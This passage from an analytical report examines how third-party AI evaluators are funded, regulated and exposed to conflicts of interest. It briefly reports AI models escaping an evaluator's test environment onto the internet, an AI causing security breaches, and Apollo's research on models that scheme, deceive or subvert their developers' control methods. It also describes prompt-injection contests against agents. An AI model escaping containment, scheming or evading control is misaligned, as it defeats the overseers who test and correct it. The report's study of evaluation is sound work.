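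Developers help to fund the first step. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for an Arena contest in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages and other material the agents would read. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, where participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. But Gray Swan may not always find enough attackers. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the work now takes more technical skill and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

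Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* argues that attacks on unreleased models give Gray Swan early warning of threats that other businesses will face. That is plausible, since businesses build their agents on the same models. Madrona also reports that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew more than tenfold in two quarters. It doesn't give the starting figure, so revenue could have grown from $200,000 to over $2 million, or from $2 million to over $20 million.

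Other companies are competing for the same customers. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet. It now attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release, and businesses use it to look for data leaks in the AI systems they deploy. In August 2026 it raised $140 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Schwartz*, and the lead investor, Apax Digital, is to get a board seat. HiddenLayer raised $100 million to improve its security software for businesses, including protection for coding agents, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. These sums show that investors expect a large market. They also mean a small evaluator with a good monitoring tool may struggle to sell it against companies with far more salespeople.

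### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. The company announced an $80 million investment on 17 September 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025). It raised $30 million from the venture firm Sequoia Capital and, a few weeks later, about $50 million from Sequoia, Redpoint and others. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* reports that Irregular had 25 employees at the time, so it had raised $3.2 million per employee.

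Irregular already had millions of dollars in revenue, and its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. The investment reportedly valued it at $450 million. If its revenue was $5 million a year, which is a guess, that valuation was 90 times revenue. A price that high makes sense only as a bet on future customers. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* notes that most companies are still early in adopting AI, and predicts that Irregular's current work "will protect the enterprises of tomorrow".

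Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had got out of Irregular's testing environment and onto the internet. Irregular accepted blame for a misconfigured internet connection and said that a particular setup in its customers' software had also contributed.

Even so, Nevo said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026) that Irregular had lost no clients and grown to 50 employees. He said Google and OpenAI had become clients, although the founders had told Calcalist a year earlier that OpenAI was already paying them. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) then reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new investment at more than three times the 2025 valuation. The deal was not final, and Irregular did not respond to questions about it.

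Nevo had an incentive to sound confident while his company was raising money, but the reported valuation suggests that investors shared his view. They most likely did so because few companies can run this kind of test on an unreleased model, and developers would have found it awkward to change supplier in the middle of an investigation. If so, an evaluator's mistakes may hurt its business less than they would in a more competitive market.

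Nevo also said that Irregular helps train the developers' models to be safer. This could be useful, since the people who find a weakness often know how to fix it. But Irregular could end up judging models it helped train, like an accountant auditing books they had kept. The new investment would add another conflict of interest, because Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI.

### Apollo's change from charity to company

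Philanthropy, by contrast, paid for most of Apollo Research's early work. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it. Apollo had signed only two commercial contracts by its 2024 review, so its investors were probably also betting on future demand.

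The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first round of investment. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not announce the amount but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take. Macroscopic, under its earlier name, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. If it has kept those shares, one of Apollo's owners has a stake in a competitor of OpenAI, where Apollo's staff are now working.

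Without the payment to the nonprofit for its intellectual property, the new shareholders could have profited from research that donors had funded. Apollo hasn't published the price, so outsiders can't tell whether it was fair. Investors, though, were probably paying mostly for Apollo's research team and reputation. Donors had helped build both, but a nonprofit can't sell its staff, and the researchers were free to move. Apollo said it had told its philanthropic funders that such a change was possible, and that it had discussed the idea publicly since 2023.

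Apollo planned to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting research into scheming, but had not settled the details as of January.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. He has one of three votes now, and would have one of five if the board grew to that size. A sixth seat would add a second mission director, but the other directors can outvote the mission directors at any board size. A mission director can object, resign or ask awkward questions, but a veto over a sale of the company would be much stronger protection.

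Apollo has also separated its researchers from its product team, which is building tools to monitor and control coding agents, starting with customers at the frontier of building or using such agents. Those customers could include the developers that Apollo evaluates, although the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company they are embedded in. Separating the teams makes it less likely that a salesperson will pressure a researcher, but it has less effect on the chief executive, who needs both teams to succeed.

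### Goodfire and the prospect of a sale

A developer was a possible buyer of Goodfire as well as a customer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

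Goodfire was not sold, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. A founder who owned 10% of the company would have made about $500 million from a $5 billion sale. An evaluator could reduce the temptation of such a payout by agreeing not to discuss a sale with a developer while assessing it or for a year afterwards.

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so OpenAI would have had to pay Anthropic for its shares if it had bought the whole company. As a minority shareholder, Anthropic would normally have no right to see the secrets of Goodfire's clients, but OpenAI still has good reason to insist on strict confidentiality while Goodfire's staff study its models.

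The main industry standard allows much closer ties than this. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it tests. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI would be unlikely to give an evaluator controlled by Anthropic access to an unreleased model, so this gap matters more for models already on sale, which an evaluator can test without permission.

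Gray Swan has a similar conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, a co-founder and its chief scientist, sits on the board of OpenAI, whose models Gray Swan tests. Madrona rightly presents the board seat as evidence of his standing in the field, but the seat also gives him duties to OpenAI. Readers of a favourable Gray Swan result about OpenAI should therefore look for a second opinion.

### When someone buys the tester

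In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026; Bloomberg, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). Promptfoo's tools help businesses find weaknesses in AI systems during development, and over a quarter of the Fortune 500 used them. The deal was subject to the usual closing conditions, and the companies did not disclose the price. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* reported that Promptfoo had raised about $22 million and was valued at about $119 million.

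OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, while continuing to develop the free open-source version. The sale did little to reduce outside scrutiny of OpenAI, because Promptfoo mostly helped businesses check their own applications. But a business that used Promptfoo to test an agent built on Anthropic's Claude would now depend on a tool owned by Anthropic's competitor.

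A sale of Irregular to a developer would do more damage. The buyer would own private tests that other developers rely on and employ people who had worked with those developers' unreleased models. Developers could protect themselves with contracts that require an evaluator to delete their data if its ownership changes, but the public would still lose an outside tester.

Established software companies buy testing firms too. Red Hat, which IBM owns, bought Chatterbox Labs to add safety testing and guardrails to its AI products. Such a purchase can bring testing to many more businesses, but the buyer will probably care more about selling its own platform than about publishing warnings on frontier models. SentinelOne, a publicly traded security company, has invested in Alice rather than buying it. The two companies sell to many of the same customers.

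Investors still have few chances to exit through a takeover. Only 13 of the 426 mergers and acquisitions that SecurityWeek tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Because there are few buyers, an interested developer has more influence over a testing company that is running out of money.

### Is a company better than a charity?

The table compares the two models, using examples from this section and earlier ones.

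| | Venture-backed company | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 | METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 |
| Pay | Salaries and shares | Salaries only |
| Speed | Irregular raised about $50 million within weeks of its first $30 million | Small grants can be quick, but many last only a year or two |
| Ownership | Shareholders can sell the company | Nobody owns it, and its assets must serve its charitable purpose |
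| Products for tested companies | Gray Swan sells to developers, and Apollo may | METR takes no payment from developers, and FAR.AI caps it |

A charity as well known as METR can raise about as much as a startup. METR's donors want it to test models and publish what it learns, so it can spend almost all of the money on that. Irregular's investors also want the company to grow, so some of their $80 million will presumably go to sales, marketing and products.

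Companies have a clearer advantage in pay. An engineer who held 0.1% of Irregular at a $450 million valuation would own shares worth $450,000. At a $1.5 billion valuation, those shares would be worth $1.5 million before dilution from the new investment. Offering shares makes it easier to compete with AI developers for staff, though employees get no cash from them until someone buys them. The shares also give every employee, including the people who write the reports, a personal reason to keep large clients happy.

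The best argument for the commercial model is that having customers other than AI developers could make an evaluator less dependent on those developers. A company that earned $100 million a year from ordinary businesses and $2 million from OpenAI could afford to lose OpenAI as a client. A charity that relies on two or three donors doesn't have this protection against losing one of them.

But investors value the developers' contracts for more than the fees. Madrona stresses that very few outside groups get to work on unreleased models, and one of Wing's partners praised Gray Swan for being "named in their system cards". A company that uses this access to impress other customers would lose part of its sales pitch if a developer ended the access. Its dependence on developers might therefore fall much more slowly than the share of its revenue that comes from them.

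Selling products to developers makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, a harsh report put a $150,000 testing contract at risk, for an expected cost of $45,000. If the same developer also paid $2 million a year for monitoring software, and the report put both contracts at the same risk, the expected cost would be $645,000. An evaluator could avoid this by selling its software only to companies whose models it doesn't test, but it would give up some of its most obvious customers, which investors would probably resist.

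The main argument for charities is that they can do work nobody will buy. A public benchmark, a long study of human performance or an investigation of a neglected danger may help everyone but earn nothing. Companies publish some research of this kind because it attracts clients and staff, but a charity can make it the main job. A developer also can't buy a charity and take its profits, although it can still hire the charity's best people.

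Becoming a charity does not make an evaluator's funding more transparent. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Companies at least tend to announce their investors, though they sometimes leave some out. Alice's announcement left out SentinelOne and Samsung, whose investments Bloomberg and the Israeli press reported.

A successful product could also draw researchers away from evaluations. Suppose Apollo's monitoring tools earned $50 million a year and its evaluations earned $2 million. Shareholders would have a reason to want the best researchers on the product team, even if nobody had complained about the evaluation reports. Better monitoring might be worth that loss if it made thousands of companies' agents safer. But the public would know less about the newest models, and the one mission director on the three-person board could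 not stop the move without persuading another director.

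## Do laws create paying customers for testing?

Investors in testing companies are partly counting on demand that doesn't exist yet, and laws could create it by making developers hire outside evaluators. To do this, a law has to meet three conditions. It must specifically require outside testing, because a developer can satisfy a general duty to test with its own staff. It must set out who qualifies as an evaluator, or the developer can hire the most lenient one it finds. And ignoring the law must cost the developer more than obeying it.

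A law that meets all three may still create customers for something other than testing. Checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures is different work from testing whether a model can break into a network. It mostly involves reading records and interviewing staff, which accountancy firms do every day.

The table applies the three conditions to the main laws, proposals and promises.

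| Rule or promise | Must developers use outsiders? | Who qualifies? | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to test models, with two exemptions | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators | Indirect, through fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, they only disclose any outside involvement | No rule | None for doing without |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Competent auditors with no financial tie to the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each time |
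| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, for compliance audits and, at the largest developers, a judgement of their safeguards | Licensed organisations for the judgement, competent auditors for the audits | Up to $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Yes, to assess models and practices | Evaluators certify themselves | The government can ask a court to block a model |
| White House framework and developers' pledges | No | Developers decide | None |

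### The European duty and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models on the European market, and *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. One way to meet these duties is to sign and follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

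AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment that, besides running their own tests, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the chapter adds that the evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. The developer has to give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Of all the rules in the table, this one comes closest to requiring what small evaluators sell. But the quoted text doesn't mention money, so a developer could apparently meet the commitment with free work by METR.

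A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe. This makes sense for a minor update, but developers now release new versions every few months, so one that releases five similar models in a year might pay for only one evaluation.

A signatory is also exempt if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. That could easily happen while evaluators have so few staff. A developer that asked late or offered too little might find nobody available, and the AI Office would have to decide whether its efforts had been reasonable. Each new evaluator makes this exemption harder to claim, so grants that expand the field also strengthen the European duty.

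The Code carries no fines of its own, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. However, a developer that ignored the Code could argue that it had met its duties under the Act in another way. Developers have also faced the threat of fines for only a few months, too short a time to show how much testing it will make them buy.

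The AI Office's own contracts could create conflicts of interest. FAR.AI, for example, advises the office on weapons risks. If a developer hired FAR.AI to meet the Code's requirement, FAR.AI would be selling the developer an evaluation while helping the office decide what a good evaluation looks like. It would need to disclose this and keep the two teams apart, or turn down one of the jobs.

### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

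California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fail the first condition. Neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report on each new frontier model when they release it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists third-party involvement among the subjects these reports cover. A developer that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. Having to disclose this might embarrass some developers into hiring an evaluator, but probably not the ones that most need testing.

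New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

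The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of "employing or contracting with" people who know about the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it has invested, and Epoch AI might have to turn down any developer whose shares it owns. But OpenAI could hire Goodfire despite Anthropic's stake, because the rule covers only interests that the auditor and developer hold in each other. A shared investor wouldn't disqualify anyone either, so Thrive could own parts of both OpenAI and Irregular without breaking the rule.

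The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The law doesn't require payment, so METR could do an audit for free.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to have the audit counts as a violation. If each missed audit were one violation, a developer that skipped three in a row would owe up to $7 million. This is probably enough to make large companies buy an audit, since few would want a public lawsuit as well, but it gives them no reason to buy an expensive one.

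SB 315 therefore meets all three conditions, but it only requires an audit of compliance. The developer writes a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and the other requirements in that section of the law. If the developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor has to establish that the tests took place, but doesn't have to run any or decide whether they were hard enough.

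Evaluators could still get testing work indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If a developer promises outside tests in its framework, the auditor will check that it bought them. But a cautious legal department might prefer a vaguer promise, and the developer can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

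The market for these audits will also be small. If eight developers qualified and each paid $500,000 a year (both numbers are guesses), the total would be $4 million, about half of what METR spent in 2024. Even at three times that price, the total would be only $12 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time for the field to build expertise, but evaluators have to pay for that expertise before any developer is required to hire them.

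### Who would license, choose and pay evaluators under federal law?

A draft federal bill that appeared in June 2026 built on the Illinois law's audit requirement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate duties. One is a yearly compliance audit for large developers, meaning those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The rules on who may do the audit and how the developer may pay for it closely follow those in Illinois.

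Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether it had followed its own rules. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard would require some evidence of what the model can do, so this duty would create much more demand for testing than an audit would.

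A new under secretary at the Department of Commerce would license IVOs. Applicants would have to submit the benchmarks and methods they planned to use, explain how they would keep these up to date, and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. They would also have to report their sources of funding and revenue. Developers' fees to evaluators are mostly secret today, so officials would learn a good deal from that rule alone.

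The developer would still choose which licensed IVO to use, and would presumably pay it. The bill bans result-based pay for compliance audits, but its section on IVOs does not, so any such ban for IVOs would have to come from the licensing rules. An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The under secretary could also order extra assessments, for example after a serious incident, which would bring IVOs more work.

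A developer that failed to retain an IVO would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois.

None of this money would come soon. The department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the department licensing the first one with room for a client, so there would be no deadline if it licensed none. If the department used all 180 days and licensed an IVO with room immediately afterwards, the deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

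Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But the draft contains no licences or standards for evaluators and would never allow the department to set any. Evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

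IVOs would also compete under the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a careful evaluator may well be slow and expensive, so developers' preferences alone would push IVOs in the direction Bullock fears. The main deterrent would be the threat of losing a licence. That threat is serious, because the department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had verified models without acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make.

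Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Anthropic shared its draft with only a few congressional offices, according to its head of federal affairs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. A group of senators including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

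The proposals matter to evaluators even before Congress votes, because both would override state laws on outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Stronger federal duties would replace the Illinois audits if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, while the Illinois competence rule might disappear before anyone had used it if Congress passed something like Anthropic's draft. An evaluator that hires auditors now for 2028 therefore takes a political risk as well as a commercial one.

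### Demand without a law

For now, the White House wants the industry to regulate itself. An official told Curi that companies understand what the administration's voluntary framework requires, and that the leading ones "need to come to a consensus on what they want". CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also voluntary (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). They may even reduce demand for private evaluators, since a developer that can cite a government test has less reason to pay for another.

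In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" for evaluators. This has led to more work than income. METR and Transluce, for example, take no fee. Developers chose the evaluators and can end the arrangements without breaking any law.

OpenAI's plan for public incident reporting, also from September, involves third-party auditors in complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but "only based on their goodwill". SaferAI could gain clients from a mandate, but he is right about the present arrangements. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, which would leave small evaluators with no role.

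Insurers might one day require tests before they cover an AI developer. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that this is difficult today because insurers have no trusted outside source of information on catastrophic AI risks, and they expect the FRONTIER Act to create one. If they are right, insurers will become customers only after a law has funded the first evaluations, so evaluators can't rely on insurers for income until then.

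Large businesses already buy testing, but mostly of their own AI systems. They have little reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus, because everyone would benefit from the study and the developer might not grant the access it requires.

### Would mandates favour small specialists or large firms?

Financial audit is a discouraging precedent for small firms. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority studied the market in 2018, the four largest accountancy firms carried out 97% of the audits of the country's biggest companies. One reason is that a multinational needs auditors in dozens of countries. A frontier developer has less need for that reach, because much of the relevant work happens at a few sites. But its directors may still prefer a firm that regulators and shareholders recognise, and a large firm can survive a lawsuit that would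 bankrupt a small one.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. It requires the largest online platforms to hire independent auditors every year, and the law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois as part of the same trend. In the first audits, published in late 2024, the large accounting firm EY audited Google and Meta, while Holistic AI, a small specialist, audited Wikipedia. Small firms can evidently win such work, though the two richest of these three clients hired a large one.

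Illinois's wording seems likely to produce a similar result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", assess the developer's internal controls and have a lead auditor certify the results, all of which is routine for an accountancy firm. The firm can meet the requirement for technical experience by contracting with specialists, so a large auditor could qualify with help from a small evaluator. If the auditor charged $1 million and paid the evaluator a fifth of that, the $200,000 would cover fewer than two tests at the average cost in the software budget.

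Large firms are already seeking this work. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, and Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that existing evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world". He said many don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary between prompts. This criticism is fair for some benchmarks, but it is also a sales pitch, and it doesn't apply to evaluators such as Apollo and FAR.AI, which study misbehaviour and weak safeguards.

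Specialists would have a better chance of becoming IVOs. An applicant needs credible tests and a plan for replacing them as models improve, and METR or SecureBio could supply these more easily than most accountants. Depending on how officials defined independence, the independence rule might exclude consultancies that earn money by installing developers' models for other clients. It might also exclude some specialists, including Irregular, which relies on developers' fees, and Gray Swan, whose co-founder sits on OpenAI's board.

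Licensed IVOs would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove one advantage of being large. However, losing a licence would hurt a small evaluator more, because a specialist might have to close altogether while a consultancy would close only one department.

A specialist could avoid applying for a licence by working as a subcontractor. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment, but the subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts, qualifications and confidentiality. The bill doesn't clearly extend the immunity to subcontractors, so before signing a contract, a small evaluator should settle who would pay for a lawsuit. METR would also have to decide whether to treat a fee from an IVO as money from the developer that hired the IVO.

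A law can't do much about the small number of customers. The FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to co-sponsor Scott Franklin, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. If five of them each paid an IVO $5 million a year, and eight developers each paid $500,000 for a compliance audit, the total would be $29 million. That could support several charities of METR's size in 2024, but it is only about 6% of the $450 million in annual revenue that the venture-backed testing company in the earlier example needed to satisfy its investors.

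## Does the payer decide which risks are tested?

With so few customers, each one could strongly influence what evaluators test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, gives the best overall picture of who pays. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some have received money from developers they help to evaluate.

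Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments that recur throughout the data. Some funders would have more links than others by chance alone, but the study found significantly more concentration than that.

Concentration alone doesn't show that funders steer the work, because a young field may rely on the few groups that started early. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) found similar concentration without looking at funding. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks it examined, and influence among benchmark authors had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal influence and 1 means one author has all of it.

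The mapping study also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. Gaps in disclosure probably make philanthropy look more important than it is, because foundations usually announce their grants while developers keep their fees confidential. For example, before OpenAI's role in FrontierMath was disclosed, a map of Epoch AI's disclosed funding would have left it out. A link between a funder and an evaluator also doesn't show that the funder paid for a particular test, let alone asked for it.

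System cards are also a selective source, because the developer can leave out a test it didn't want. A study based on the evaluators' own publications might find more outside work, and on different risks.

### Who pays for which tests?

For some risks, the main payer is fairly clear. Developers hire Irregular for cyber tests, while donors pay for METR's work on autonomy. That work includes testing Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic cites this testing as consistent with its view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research.

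Scheming is harder to classify. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 assessments for system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, 12 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Apollo may have charged fees for some of these, but it relied mostly on grants in its early years and now has investors.

An unusual mix of public and charitable money funds tests for manipulation. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, another nonprofit, for manipulation tests that the EU AI Office needs. The AI Office's contract for this risk is worth about €1.2 million. The Commission chose the subject, but donors are paying a substantial part of the cost.

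No comparable outside payer funds tests of child safety and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and presents them as OpenAI's own. The same card adds results from Gray Swan for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read.

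| Risk | Main payer for outside tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Developers | Anthropic has hired Irregular |
| Biological weapons | Governments and donors | The European Commission pays a consortium that includes SecureBio |
| Autonomy and automated AI research | Donors | METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Scheming | Donors at first, now probably investors | Apollo tested GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after a $2.2 million grant for general support |
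| Manipulation | The European Commission and donors | Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 |
| Child safety and mental health | No established payer | None |

The British government's contracts also favour cyber tests. Three of the DSIT awards listed earlier were only for cyber work and totalled about £1.2 million. Rethink Priorities UK received another £5 million for cyber and autonomy together. Two awards for chemistry and biology totalled about £635,000. None of the descriptions mentions children, mental health or manipulation, although the £2.3 million evaluation fund may have paid for tests on any of these.

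### Payers, missions and sales

Payers choose some of the topics. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for benchmarks required relevance to global catastrophic risk, and the European tender divided its money by risk before anyone bid. The developers' AI Safety Fund issued separate calls for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and another that covered AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Developers have their own reasons for preferring certain tests. Many of their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which outside assessments a developer needs depends partly on how close its model is to a threshold, what expertise the developer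 has and which risks concern it. By contrast, Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework formally tracks manipulation. A developer without a manipulation threshold has less reason to pay for manipulation tests.

But the thresholds didn't come only from the developers. The team that became METR was already arguing for policies of this kind in 2023. If an evaluator persuades a developer to promise tests for a risk, and the developer later asks for those tests, it is misleading to say the developer chose the topic.

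Apollo's history is the best evidence that some evaluators choose their own subject and then look for money. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, it built a demonstration of a language model deceiving its user under pressure. By its first anniversary in May 2024, it described itself as focusing on "risks from deceptively aligned AI systems", meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' aims (Apollo Research (2024)). Its first assessment for an OpenAI system card came that August. In its 2026 pilot at OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo has taken money from foundations, a government and investors, yet its main question has hardly changed.

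Payers still matter. Apollo started with Open Philanthropy's money, while a group with an equally firm plan to study something else, such as AI's effects on teenagers, might have closed for lack of a donor. Looking only at evaluators that survived makes a clear mission seem to attract money, because it leaves out the groups whose missions attracted none.

The ties to effective altruism that Bak-Coleman criticises could have a similar effect. If donors worried about existential risks were mostly funding people who already agreed with them, they didn't need to tell any evaluator what to test.

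Cost explains less than it seems to about which risks are tested. Cyber tests suit small evaluators because a computer can usually check whether a model broke into a network. But biology attracts plenty of outside money even though a laboratory trial can cost around $2 million, while FAR.AI could test whether a model would try to manipulate people without running a laboratory. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list other practical obstacles, including rare expertise, classified information and the need for deep access to a model. They consider deception difficult to assess without methods that examine a model's inner workings. But Apollo's 16 assessments suggest that there is more outside testing for scheming than one would expect if difficulty decided which risks were tested.

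The choice of tests may depend more on whether the results help to sell the model. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that alarming findings about a model's abilities can benefit its developer because they are also evidence of progress. A model that can plan a deception or find a serious software flaw must be capable of other difficult work. A finding that a chatbot encourages an eating disorder doesn't help the developer in this way, and it might help someone sue the company. This explanation fits the table fairly well, but it can't explain why donors, who have no model to advertise, fund tests of the same abilities.

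It seems most plausible that founders usually choose the subject and payers decide which founders can afford to continue. Developers then strongly influence which of the resulting tests appear in a system card.

### What evidence would settle the question?

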